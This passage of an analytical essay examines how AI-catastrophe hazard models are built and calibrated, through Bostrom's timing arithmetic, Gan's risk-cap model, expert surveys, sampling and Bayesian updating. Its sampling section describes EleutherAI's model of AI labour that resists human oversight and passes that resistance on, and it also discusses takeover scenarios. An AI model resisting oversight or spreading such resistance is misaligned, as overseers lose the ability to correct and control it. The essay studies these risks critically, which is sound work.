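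He assumes that people now alive have 40 more years on average without superintelligence. With it, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. The average remaining life would then be about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence kills everyone at once with probability x, launching now gives the longer life expectancy when

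(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below 97.1 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent.

The 97 percent figure depends heavily on counting very distant years. If we keep Bostrom's death rates but count only the life-years within a fixed period, the limits are much lower.

| Period counted | Highest acceptable probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
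| 10 years | 11% |
| 50 years | 42% |
| 100 years | 62% |
| No limit | 97% |

Discounting has a similar effect. At 3 percent a year, 1,400 expected years are worth about as much as 33 undiscounted ones, and the limit falls to 44 percent.

Bostrom then lets people wait while safety improves. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and g the rate at which safety work shrinks the probability that a launch ends in catastrophe. Waiting exposes people to m₀ but makes the launch safer. Without discounting, expected life-years are highest if the launch happens once the probability has fallen to

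(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + g)

If safety work removes 10 percent of the launch risk each year, g is 0.105 and this comes to 18.6 percent. From an initial risk of 20 percent, the wait is therefore only eight months. A discount rate r is added to the denominator, which lowers the acceptable risk and lengthens the wait. The full tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* include these cases:

| Launch risk removed each year | Risk if launched now | Best wait, no discounting | Best wait, 3% discounting |
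|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | None | Never launch |
| 1% | 50% | None | 29 years |
| 10% | 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 10% | 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |

The longest waits come at moderate rates of progress, because a long wait is unnecessary when progress is very fast and pointless when it is very slow. Discounting matters most when progress is slow, because the risk hardly changes and the decision to launch depends on whether the benefit justifies that risk.

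In a more detailed model, safety work goes fastest just after the first capable system exists, since researchers can then test that system directly. In one scenario, they remove risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, 25 percent for the next year, and 5 percent or less after that. The best pause is about four months if the initial risk is 5 percent, 1.3 years if it is 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years if it is 80 percent or more. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. He does not present this as a policy recommendation, and he lists many ways a real pause could go wrong, such as driving development into secret or military programmes.

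People who expect to live longer should wait longer. If safety work removes 10 percent of the risk a year, the formula above implies that someone with ten years left should accept a launch at a 48 percent risk of catastrophe, while someone with 60 years left should wait until the risk is 13 percent. Bostrom accepts that the old and the ill have different interests from the young and healthy. If medicine cut death rates without superintelligence, everyone would have more time to wait. In the detailed scenario with a 50 percent initial risk, the best pause grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years if the death rate falls to 1 in 1,400 beforehand.

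The restriction to existing people matters even more. Suppose a planner cares only about whether humanity survives, and the only danger in waiting is a 0.1 percent yearly chance of some other existential catastrophe. That chance replaces the 2.5 percent yearly death rate, because ordinary deaths do not end humanity. If launch risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait is 29 years instead of eight months. Bostrom deliberately set this impersonal analysis aside, and he notes that in his 2003 work he found very long delays could be justified on such grounds.

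### Objections to Bostrom's restriction

Commenters on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* mostly objected to this choice of perspective rather than to the calculations. One argued that living people want things a count of healthy life-years leaves out, such as for their children to be happy and for the world not to end. Bostrom answered that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one, and that the wish for the world to continue belongs in the impersonal analysis. But people alive today hold that wish, so even a calculation confined to their interests would have to include it, and it could easily outweigh some of the extra centuries of life.

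Another commenter argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have staked everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably be extinct. The arithmetic supports this objection. An acceptable risk of 97 percent means that people should take any gamble with more than a 3 percent chance of a 1,400-year life, even if losing kills everyone. People with 40 years left would reach the same answer in any generation. A defender could reply that no earlier generation had even a 3 percent chance. That is probably true, but it means that past generations avoided extinction because they lacked the opportunity to gamble, and the principle would have given them no reason to refuse.

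A third participant defended the restriction by citing falling birth rates as a sign that most people care mainly about themselves, their families and their friends. This shows at most that people don't want many descendants, since someone without children may still care a great deal whether humanity continues.

Bostrom told the critics that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it may be one component of a more plausible view. He also accepted that people might quote the result out of context to support going faster. In his own copy, he writes that it is "clear" that individual life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, while in the forum version he calls this "plausible". "Plausible" fits better because the result depends on a 1,400-year lifespan that nobody has shown to be achievable.

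### Value judgements and practical cut-offs

Bostrom's restriction is a moral position that he states openly. Someone who holds it would keep it even with a perfect forecast of the next million years, so only a moral argument can change that person's mind. The same is true of pure time preference. Gan's cut-off at the end of the takeoff period instead depends on the factual claim that the danger ends there, which would be refuted by evidence that very capable systems remained dangerous.

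Other horizons are set only to make the calculation possible. In Gan's model, computing power keeps doubling every six months, so the value of services doubles every year after the takeoff period, far faster than the 3 percent discount rate. Their total value over all time is infinite, a problem in any cost-benefit analysis where growth exceeds discounting. Gan therefore reports the loss over two and five years. Once development is complete, the lab supplies the same services as before, so the loss is fixed while the total keeps growing. Over a long enough period, the percentage loss from any temporary restriction would approach zero.

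Bostrom, too, uses a finite period when he calculates how people should respond to repeated safety tests, because a computer has to work backwards from a last date. The cut-off does no harm if it comes late enough, which a modeller can check by doubling the period and rerunning the calculation. In the example with danger between levels 1 and 3, the probabilities at half, normal and double speed have all stopped changing by year 6, so any later end date will do. In the ever-rising worked example, the probabilities stop changing only when they are close to 100 percent under every policy. No end date can then show which policy is safer in the long run, so the modeller has to compare something else, such as the average number of years before catastrophe.

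## Setting the parameters from expert judgement

After choosing the shape of the hazard and the date when counting stops, a modeller still needs values for the parameters. In Gan's papers, the values that set the level of danger trace back to a few sentences in a blog post.

### An example becomes a target

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, lists ways for the US government to slow frontier AI. One option is to have outside assessors estimate how much existential risk each company creates, and to cap that risk. In the post's hypothetical example, the assessors conclude that the takeoff period would last 18 months at full speed and carry a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover, and that the cap could reduce that chance to around 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China. The post gives these figures "for the sake of example",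 in a sentence that begins by acknowledging great uncertainty about how fast takeoff will be and how hard it is to align AI with human intentions.

The event is also hard to define. According to a footnote, an AI takeover would probably happen in many steps. "Takeover" could mean that a chief executive can no longer turn off the company's data centre, or that more than a billion people are dead. The first could happen without the second, so a forecaster's probability depends on which meaning they have in mind.

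In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan adopts the 18 months, the 75 percent and the 40 percent as targets, and writes that the results show what the example implies and are not estimates. Gan is less careful in the abstract, which compares a policy that leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe with a 75 percent risk at full speed in a "calibrated scenario". The abstract does not mention that the 75 percent began as an illustration.

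### From two percentages to a hazard curve

Gan first converts the probabilities, 75 percent without regulation and 40 percent with it, into cumulative hazards of 1.386 and 0.511. Regulation cuts the probability by 47 percent but the cumulative hazard by 63 percent, and the model has to reproduce the cut in hazard.

The total of 1.386 then has to be spread over the capability index. Under Gan's exponential, be^(κF), the lower half of the index holds a share of the danger equal to (e^(κ/2) − 1)/(e^κ − 1), which simplifies to 1/(e^(κ/2) + 1). If this share is one quarter, e^(κ/2) is 3, so κ is 2 ln 3, or about 2.20. For the total to be 1.386, b must be about 0.381.

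The one-quarter share is a guess about where the danger lies. The next table shows the results for other shares, with b refitted for each and Gan's full-speed path unchanged.

| Share of danger in the upper half | κ | Monthly hazard at the start | Monthly hazard at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.0171 | 0.48 |
| 75% (Gan's choice) | 2.20 | 0.0047 | 1.20 |
| 90% | 4.39 | 0.0009 | 2.15 |

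Every row gives a 75 percent probability of catastrophe over the 18 months, but the starting hazard in the top row is 18 times that in the bottom row. A regulator who wanted to know how dangerous it is to wait at the start of the period would get very different answers depending on the row.

Because Gan counts half of the full-speed danger as state hazard, 0.00235 of the starting 0.0047 a month remains during a pause.

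### Solving for the value of safety research

The 40 percent target determines how productive safety research is. To use it, Gan treats regulation as if it were a 12-month pause at the very start of the takeoff period, during which safety research continues at its usual share of computing power and the lab's stock of computing power stands still. Afterwards the lab follows the full-speed path exactly, a year late. If m is the monthly gain in safety knowledge, the cumulative hazard must satisfy

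0.00235(1 − e^(−12m))/m + 1.386e^(−12m) = 0.511

The left-hand term is the danger of holding the first system for a year while knowledge accumulates. The next term is the danger of the full-speed run, scaled down by a year of learning.

If waiting added no danger, e^(−12m) would be 0.511/1.386, or 0.368, and m would be 0.083. Research must also offset the small danger that waiting adds, which raises m to 0.086 and gives the 8.3 percent monthly reduction used earlier.

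Gan gives the solution as 0.086116 in a companion paper, although the target was only "around 40%". The fitted value changes considerably with the target, and even more with the assumptions about how regulation works.

| Change to the fit | Later hazard removed by a month of safety research |
|---|---|
| None | 8.3% |
| Regulation reduces the probability to 35% | 9.6% |
| Regulation reduces the probability to 45% | 7.0% |
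| Regulation works like a 6-month pause | 15.6% |
| Regulation works like a 24-month pause | 4.4% |
| Half of the fall in cumulative hazard has other causes | 3.3% |

The last row deserves the most attention, because the AI Futures Project expects other causes to matter. It argues that a cap on risk would push companies to choose safer but more expensive designs, spend more on monitoring AI systems, and withdraw a system caught misbehaving. It also wants the slowdown to come late in the takeoff period, when extra time is most valuable. Gan fits the model as if the whole reduction came from research done during an early pause, and labels this a modelling assumption. If the cap worked partly by getting dangerous systems withdrawn, the fitted value would overstate how much a month of research reduces risk, and a regulator who ordered a pause relying on that value would get less safety than the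 model predicted.

The main inputs of the scenario therefore have quite different standing.

| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Length of takeoff period at full speed | 18 months | Judgement, offered as an example |
| Probability of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | Judgement, offered as an example |
| Probability with regulation | About 40% | Judgement, offered as an example |
| Time a rival needs to catch up | About 12 months | Judgement |
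| What regulation amounts to | A 12-month pause at the start | Assumption |
| Danger in the upper half of the index | 75% | Assumption |
| State hazard's share at full speed | 50% | Assumption |
| Growth of computing power | Doubles every 6 months | Assumption that follows a measured trend |
| Gain in research speed from better AI | Tenfold by the end | Assumption |
| Computing power for safety research | 5% | Assumption |
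| Speed of capability research, θ | 0.0175 | Fitted to the 18 months |
| Scale of the hazard, b | 0.381 | Fitted to the 75% |
| Monthly gain in safety knowledge, m | 0.086 | Fitted to the 40% |

The model has three parameters fitted to three targets, so it matches them exactly and no target is left to test it against. Changing one judgement can also force the modeller to invent another. For a less alarming version, Gan lowers the full-speed probability to 25 percent, but the AI Futures Project never said how far regulation would lower that figure. Gan therefore assumes 10 percent with regulation, which cuts the cumulative hazard in the same proportion as before.

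The model has no solution for some expert judgements. In the companion paper on competing labs, no strength of commercial rivalry can reproduce the assumed pace of racing if regulation leaves a probability above about 49 percent, or if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. If an expert had said "around 50" percent instead of "around 40", that version of the model would have had no solution.

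### One probability cannot place a threshold

Gan's index has no threshold to estimate. A threshold model has at least two unknowns, the point where danger begins and the rate at which it grows, and one probability is not enough to determine both.

If an expert puts the probability of catastrophe within ten years at 30 percent, the cumulative hazard by year 10 must be −ln(0.7), or about 0.357. If capability crosses the threshold in year s and the yearly hazard then rises linearly from zero, the cumulative hazard by year 10 is half the slope multiplied by (10 − s)². For any s before year 10, some slope gives 0.357.

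| Threshold crossed in | Yearly rise in the hazard | Probability by year 8 | By year 10 | By year 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 0.011 | 18% | 30% | 61% |
| Year 6 | 0.045 | 9% | 30% | 84% |
| Year 9 | 0.713 | 0 | 30% | Nearly 100% |

The expert's opinion supports all three rows equally well, but the rows range from a danger that builds slowly over most of the decade to a sudden one that leaves nine safe years and then almost no chance of survival. A modeller who publishes one of these rows has chosen how the risk is spread over time without the expert's help.

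Asking the same expert about year 15 would narrow down the threshold, s. The ratio of the two cumulative hazards is ((15 − s)/(10 − s))², which can be solved for s. An answer of 70 percent by year 15 puts the threshold at year 4.0, while 65 percent puts it at year 3.0 and 75 percent at year 4.9. People usually round such answers to the nearest 5 or 10 points, so rounding alone can move the threshold by a year or more. An answer of 50 percent puts it almost three years before the model starts. The modeller would then have to conclude either that some danger exists already or that the hazard doesn't rise in a straight line, and would need to ask about a third date to tell which.

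### Which catastrophe, by when

Many other people have given probabilities of an AI catastrophe, so a modeller might hope to replace the 75 percent with a more broadly based estimate. As alternatives, Gan mentions the forecasting group Samotsvety's 2022 forecast of a 25 percent chance of takeover by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent.

The surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group that has questioned AI researchers since 2016. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. It wrote to 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published at leading AI venues, heard back from about a tenth of them, and analysed 1,580 of the answers. Respondents put the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent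 and severe loss of human power, at a median of 10 percent and a mean of 18.3 percent.

Neither figure describes a shared opinion. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that a quarter of the researchers answered 1 percent or less and a quarter answered 25 percent or more. Converted to cumulative hazards, 1 percent and 25 percent differ by a factor of 29. The choice of summary also affects the apparent trend. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent for the 2023 survey. Fitting the hazard to the median would have doubled it between the two surveys, while fitting it to the mean would have raised it by 14 percent.

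The method of averaging experts' estimates also affects the result. If one expert says 1 percent and another says 75 percent, the average probability is 38 percent. Averaging their cumulative hazards and converting that average back to a probability gives 50 percent.

A panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute comes closer to what a hazard modeller needs, because it ties the probability to AI progress and asks about several dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert answered:

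| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts thus expect much more danger from more capable systems. But in the rapid scenario, their answers imply that the hazard falls from about 0.2 percent a year until 2050 to about 0.1 percent a year after that. A hazard that rose linearly from zero in 2026 and produced the same 10 percent cumulative risk by 2100 would produce only 1.1 percent by 2050. The experts may expect protections to catch up, since many wrote that rapid progress is dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. The medians for the three dates may also belong to different people, in which case no single expert holds this view. Either way, these answers do not support a hazard that keeps rising for decades.

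Individual insiders often give higher figures. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who works on AI alignment at Anthropic, as putting the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10 percent. The article's summary changes the period to "this decade". A 10 percent probability spread over ten years is a hazard of about 0.011 a year, but spread over the time left before the end of 2030 it is more than twice that.

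Placed side by side, the figures turn out to answer different questions.

| Whose figure | Probability | Event | Period and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 75% | Irreversible AI takeover | An 18-month takeoff at full speed |
| Samotsvety | 25% | Takeover by misaligned AI | To 2100 |
| AI researchers | 10% (median) | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | No end date |
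| Expert panel | 10% (median) | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | To 2100, if progress by 2030 is rapid |
| Hubinger | Over 10% | Human extinction | The next ten years |

Three rows list estimates of roughly 10 percent, but each is for a different outcome. The expert panel's definition includes an AI-designed disease that killed 15 percent of humanity, even if the survivors recovered, in which case the AI researchers' definition would exclude it. A permanent AI takeover that killed no one would meet only the researchers' definition.

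The conditions attached to an estimate can matter more than which event it covers. Suppose a full-speed takeoff has a one in three chance of happening by 2100, and there is no risk of takeover without one. A 75 percent risk during takeoff then gives Samotsvety's 25 percent overall. A modeller who used 25 percent as the risk during the 18-month takeoff would set the cumulative hazard at 0.288 instead of 1.386, nearly five times too low, and would wrongly believe that the two sources disagreed.

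Forecasts may also account for the policies that a model is supposed to evaluate. A reader commenting on Hanania's essay argued that some optimistic forecasts surely allow for the chance that governments will ban or restrict the technology. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters did think that smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity, and its median expert saw a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI release on safety grounds by 2030. A modeller who treated such a forecast as the risk without regulation, and then subtracted the benefit of regulation, would count that benefit twice.

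Experts give much higher probabilities when the threshold for catastrophe is lower. The Institute's median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in one event by 2050. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. For 18 of 24 types of risk, they put the probability within five years above 10 percent under business as usual.

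Those answers are hard to reconcile. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance that at least one would reach that level by 2030 would be over 85 percent, yet the Institute's experts gave an event with a lower threshold no more than a one in four chance by 2031. The 18 risks overlap, so 85 percent is too high, and the 272 experts may have counted losses that build up over many incidents. Even so, a modeller would get very different hazard rates from the two panels.

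### How far to trust the forecasters

Portfolio reports a warning in the AI Impacts survey that even expert opinion may be inaccurate about unprecedented events. The limited evidence about accuracy concerns who responds, how the questions are worded and the forecasters' record on other subjects.

Estimates depend heavily on who answers. At a public event at Harvard, the audience answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey, and their mean answer before the talks was 50.5 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference from the survey's result mainly to self-selection, and also to small changes in wording and the two years between the surveys. The AI Impacts sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less. Interviews with company insiders don't correct this underrepresentation. *Šance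 na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report from SMARTmania, describes a series in which Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about one half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 percent or more. The nonprofit behind the series, Palisade Research, found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that they are not representative.

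Wording also affects the answers, even within one survey. When AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, they gave a 50% chance by 2042. When it asked about the automation of every occupation, the date was 2098. Some of the questions about extinction also differ in the period they cover. In *ai impacts survey december 2023 edition*, a forum discussion of an earlier round, a commenter attributed part of a gap between two answers to only one question specifying "within 100 years".

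Forecasts of AI progress have also been unstable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field's methods, notes that the median date for human-level machine intelligence moved 13 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. A shift that large in one year means that the 2022 group failed to anticipate much of what happened next. The review also describes a 2025 survey in which experts disagreed widely about a question that mathematicians can eventually settle, whether AI will solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 percent or more, and another quarter put it at 30 percent or less.

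A good record on such questions would be some reason to trust a forecaster, but it is weak evidence that their very small probabilities are accurate. Suppose someone gives each of 100 unrelated events a 1 percent chance, and none of them happens. That result has a 37 percent chance if the forecasts are right and a 90 percent chance if the true probability of each event is 0.1 percent, so even after a long record like this, the forecasts could well be ten times too high.

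Language models can supply more forecasts, but their close agreement is poor evidence of accuracy. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. The median answer was 10.0 percent, and nine tenths of the answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, a far narrower range than the surveyed researchers gave. Developers train these models on much of the same text, which very likely includes reports of the surveys, so the 241 answers may amount to a single opinion.

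### Sampling over assumed ranges

A modeller can use Monte Carlo sampling instead of defending a single value for each parameter. The modeller gives each parameter a range, draws a random value from each range, runs the model, and repeats this thousands of times. The modeller can then report how often the runs end in catastrophe, or plot a band that contains most of them.

EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, used this method in a 2026 model of whether people can keep control of the AI systems that build other AI systems, though this is not a hazard-rate model. It tracks the share of AI labour that is "uncooperative", meaning it resists human oversight and tends to pass that resistance on to later systems. The share starts at 5 percent. It grows when cooperative work accidentally produces uncooperative systems, which EleutherAI calls leakage, and when uncooperative systems reproduce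 their own traits. It shrinks when people and cooperative systems detect and fix misbehaviour.

With EleutherAI's central values, the uncooperative share settles at about 25 percent, well above the 10 percent line that EleutherAI uses, somewhat arbitrarily, to mark high risk. Halving the leakage brings the share below that line. Of the sampled runs, 35 percent end well. The charts show bands that contain 85 percent of the runs.

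Once the parameters are set, each run of this model has only one possible outcome, so the 35 percent comes entirely from the parameter ranges and how often the sampling picks each part of them. EleutherAI says that several of the most important parameters, including leakage and the ability of uncooperative systems to reproduce their traits, rest only on weak proxies and broad theoretical arguments. If the leakage range were centred on half its present value, more runs would end well, even without any new evidence about AI.

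A simple hazard-rate model shows how much the sampling rule alone can affect the results. Suppose the hazard is constant and a modeller knows only that it lies between 0.001 and 0.1 a year. The modeller could treat every value in the range as equally likely, or treat every doubling as equally likely, so that a hazard between 0.001 and 0.002 comes up as often as one between 0.04 and 0.08. Both are common ways of expressing ignorance.

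| Sampling rule | Median probability over ten years | Average probability | Middle 85% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value equally likely | 40% | 37% | 8% to 60% |
| Every doubling equally likely | 10% | 17% | 1% to 51% |

Both rows use the same range and the same model, but their medians differ by a factor of four. Running the model a million times instead of a thousand would make each row more precise without bringing the two rows closer together. The bands can shrink only if someone finds a reason to narrow the range, unlike the margin of error in an opinion poll, which shrinks as more people answer.

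Ranges can also hide assumptions about how parameters are correlated. Suppose catastrophe requires both high leakage and easy evasion of monitoring, and each has a 10 percent chance. If a modeller samples them independently, both occur in about 1 percent of runs, but if the same difficulty causes both, they could occur together in nearly 10 percent.

Sampling is more useful for finding out which unknowns matter. EleutherAI warns against reading its model as a prediction of one likely path, and uses it to look for uncertainties that flip the outcome. In its results, changing the initial uncooperative share does not affect the final share, but modest changes in leakage do. That is a good reason to spend money on measuring leakage, and it holds over a wide range of starting values.

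Using very wide parameter ranges does not change a model's equations. EleutherAI calibrates its model as if all AI misbehaviour were self-propagating. It says this is not true today but expects it to become closer to the truth. If only a tenth of misbehaviour were self-propagating, the uncooperative share would end up at about 1.5 percent instead of 25 percent. The model also holds leakage constant within each run. In *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, a new system turns against its developers quite suddenly, and EleutherAI has to raise leakage to 0.9 partway through a run to imitate this. None of the runs behind its bands includes such a jump, so the equations can only produce bands in which control is lost smoothly.

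## What can be learned when no catastrophe has occurred

Modellers use expert judgement to set a hazard model's starting values and can then revise them with experience. So far, the only direct evidence is that no AI catastrophe has occurred. How much modellers can learn from this depends on how probable that outcome was under each version of the model.

### The likelihood of a clean record

If a model's hazard rates are right, the probability of getting through a period without a catastrophe is e^(−H), where H is the hazard rate integrated over the period. By Bayes' rule, a period without a catastrophe multiplies the odds between two versions of a model by the ratio of these probabilities, called likelihoods. It therefore favours the version with the lower H, but only strongly if that version's likelihood is many times the other's.

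Fudenberg and Koh set the hazard to exactly zero below a capability threshold. Until the threshold is crossed, H is zero and the likelihood of seeing no catastrophe is 1, however steeply the hazard rises above the threshold. A clean record up to that point therefore cannot be used to tell a version of the model in which crossing is mildly risky from one in which it is almost certainly fatal.

In the earlier worked example, capability crosses the threshold in year 2. One expert's 25 percent probability of catastrophe by year 10 implied that the hazard rises by 0.009 per year, and a more pessimistic expert's 75 percent implied a rise of 0.043 per year. Suppose an observer initially thinks the two experts are equally likely to be right.

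| No catastrophe by | Likelihood, 25% version | Likelihood, 75% version | Probability that the 75% version is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Year 3 | 0.996 | 0.979 | 49.6% |
| Year 5 | 0.960 | 0.823 | 46% |
| Year 8 | 0.851 | 0.459 | 35% |

The observer learns almost nothing until the danger is substantial. The record is moderately informative by year 8, but by then the hazard in the 75 percent version is already 0.26 a year.

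Gan's index has no threshold, so even the first month of the takeoff period provides a little evidence. By Gan's formulas, only about 11 percent of the cumulative hazard falls in the first 12 months. An observer who initially considered the 75 percent scenario and the same scenario refitted to 25 percent equally likely would still give the 75 percent scenario a 47 percent chance after a first year without a catastrophe. If that scenario were right, the probability of catastrophe in the remaining six months would be 71 percent.

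Successful restraint also produces no evidence of this kind. The two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model know how dangerous it is to exceed the threshold. Real firms that stayed exactly at the threshold would be safe, but they would never find out whether the hazard they were avoiding was 1 percent a year or 3 percent.

*Technology Speed Limits* (2026), an economic model of learning about dangerous technology, calls the 2023 open letter for a pause on giant AI experiments premature in hindsight, partly because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm. The lack of harm is reasonable evidence that the systems built since 2023 were not very dangerous, but it is much weaker evidence about their successors, which could be the first to cross a threshold.

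### What twelve safe months rule out

Suppose capability has crossed the threshold and the hazard then stays constant at λ a month. The probability of 12 months without a catastrophe is e^(−12λ), which falls to 0.05 when λ is 0.25. Any higher hazard would make such a year less than 5 percent likely, so 0.25 a month is the 95 percent upper bound on λ.

That bound is barely reassuring. If the hazard were 0.25 a month, the cumulative hazard over the next year would be 3 and the probability of catastrophe would be 95 percent. This probability matches the bound's 95 percent confidence level because the bound is defined as the hazard at which a year without catastrophe has only a 5 percent chance, and the coming year is as long as the past one.

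Doctors use the same calculation for complications they have not yet seen. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder for surgeons, takes the "rule of three" from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. If none of n patients suffers a complication, the 95 percent upper bound on its chance is about 3/n. Surgeons can lower the bound by treating more patients, but there is only one world to observe, so the bound on catastrophe falls only as time passes. Lowering it to 0.01 a month, close to the AI Futures Project's example of a cap for one company, would take 300 months without a catastrophe, or 25 years.

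The bound is even looser if the hazard rises over time. If it starts at zero when capability crosses the threshold and then rises linearly, twelve months without a catastrophe are compatible, at the same 95 percent level, with a hazard of 0.5 a month by the end of the year. If the hazard kept rising at that rate, the probability of catastrophe in the following year would be 99.99 percent.

A best estimate of the hazard, unlike an upper bound, requires starting beliefs about it. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that different ways of expressing ignorance can give conflicting advice when nothing has happened yet. The conflict is severe here. If the starting weight on each hazard λ is proportional to λ^(a−1), the chance of surviving k more months after n safe ones is (n/(n + k))^a, which depends on the choice of a.

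| Starting beliefs | a | Probability of catastrophe in the next 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Every value equally likely | 1 | 50% |
| A common compromise, with weight 1/√λ | 0.5 | 29% |
| Every doubling equally likely, with no lower limit | 0 | 0% |

All three rows use the same 12 safe months. In the last row, the starting beliefs include hazards arbitrarily close to zero, and a single safe period is enough to move all the probability to those hazards.

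Winkler and colleagues also argue that a deliberately cautious estimate can lead to a worse decision later. Suppose an operator could replace a system that has run safely for a year with an untried one that engineers estimate has a hazard of 0.1 a month. Using the upper bound of 0.25 for the old system makes the replacement look safer, even if everything else known about the old system suggests a hazard near 0.01. They advise being "candid" rather than "conservative" and putting all the available information into the starting beliefs. For AI catastrophe, that information is mostly expert judgement, whose weaknesses are already clear.

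### Averaging over an uncertain hazard

Uncertainty about the hazard also changes the forecast, even before any new evidence arrives. Suppose the hazard is constant and equally likely to be zero or 0.2 a year. A modeller might use the average, 0.1, which gives a cumulative hazard of 2 over 20 years and an 86 percent probability of catastrophe.

The correct calculation averages the probability of catastrophe over the two possible hazards. If the hazard is zero, the probability is zero. If the hazard is 0.2, H is 4 and the probability is 98 percent. The average is 49 percent.

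| Period | Using the average hazard | Averaging the outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 5 years | 39% | 32% |
| 20 years | 86% | 49% |
| Forever | 100% | 50% |

The average hazard is a fair approximation over one year but a poor one over decades. Using it means assuming that the world faces a moderate danger every year, but there is an even chance that the world faces none, so the probability of catastrophe can never exceed 50 percent. The average hazard always overstates this probability because e^(−H) curves upwards, so the average of the survival probabilities is higher than the survival probability at the average H.

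The same result appears when the forecast is updated over time. The likelihood of five safe years is 1 if the hazard is zero and e^(−1), or 0.368, if it is 0.2 a year. After those five years, the probability of the dangerous case falls from 50 percent to 0.368/1.368, or 27 percent, and the expected hazard falls from 0.1 to 0.054 a year. After ten safe years, the expected hazard is 0.024. It falls even though nothing has become safer, because worlds with the higher hazard are more likely to have ended, which makes a surviving world more likely to have the lower one.

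### When capability has moved on

This updating assumes that the hazard is constant. Five safe years with one AI system are evidence about that system, but frontier systems change during that time. If the length of the tasks they can complete doubles every four months, it doubles 15 times in five years.

How much of the evidence applies to a new system depends on how closely its hazard is related to the old one's. If the two hazards are the same, the probability that the new system's hazard is 0.2 stays at 27 percent. If the new hazard is unrelated and equally likely to be zero or 0.2, that probability returns to 50 percent. An observer who thinks these two possibilities are equally likely should assign 38 percent. No safety record can establish which possibility is correct, because that depends on whether the new system can do something dangerous that the old one could not.

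A modeller who assumes that the hazard follows a straight line and estimates its slope from early years is implicitly assuming that mild early danger predicts severe later danger. If the true hazard jumps at a higher level, the early record can't show how large the jump will be. Danger can even grow while no catastrophe occurs, as in the earlier tipping-point example, where each level passed safely made the next one riskier.

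### Counting incidents that could have been worse

Engineers who have too few disasters to count can count lesser incidents and estimate how often one would escalate:

hazard rate = rate of incidents × chance that an incident escalates

If incidents happen ten times a year and one in a thousand would lead to disaster, the hazard is 0.01 a year. Incidents of different severity need separate calculations, and the total hazard is the sum of the results.

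The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used this method since 1979. Its analysts look for precursors, which are events that could have severely damaged a reactor core if more equipment had failed. They map the failures that did happen onto the accident sequences in a model of the plant, then calculate the chance that core damage would have followed (NRC 1999). For example, suppose a reactor needs at least one of two pumps for cooling, and each independently fails to start one time in 100. If one pump fails, the chance that cooling fails too is 1 in 100. Analysts also assess equipment found out of order, even if nothing required its use, because an accident could have happened while it was unavailable.

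An event counts as a precursor if its calculated chance of leading to core damage is at least one in a million. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* reports that 262 of 63,005 events and conditions from 1969 to 2005 met that threshold. Twenty-six had a chance above 1 in 1,000, and three, including a fire at the Browns Ferry plant, had a chance above 1 in 10. Adding up the lowest chance each event could have had gives at least 0.36 expected core-damage accidents, of which the three worst events contribute 0.30. A raw count of incidents is therefore a poor measure of danger, because a few severe incidents can account for most of it.

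### The AI incidents of 2026

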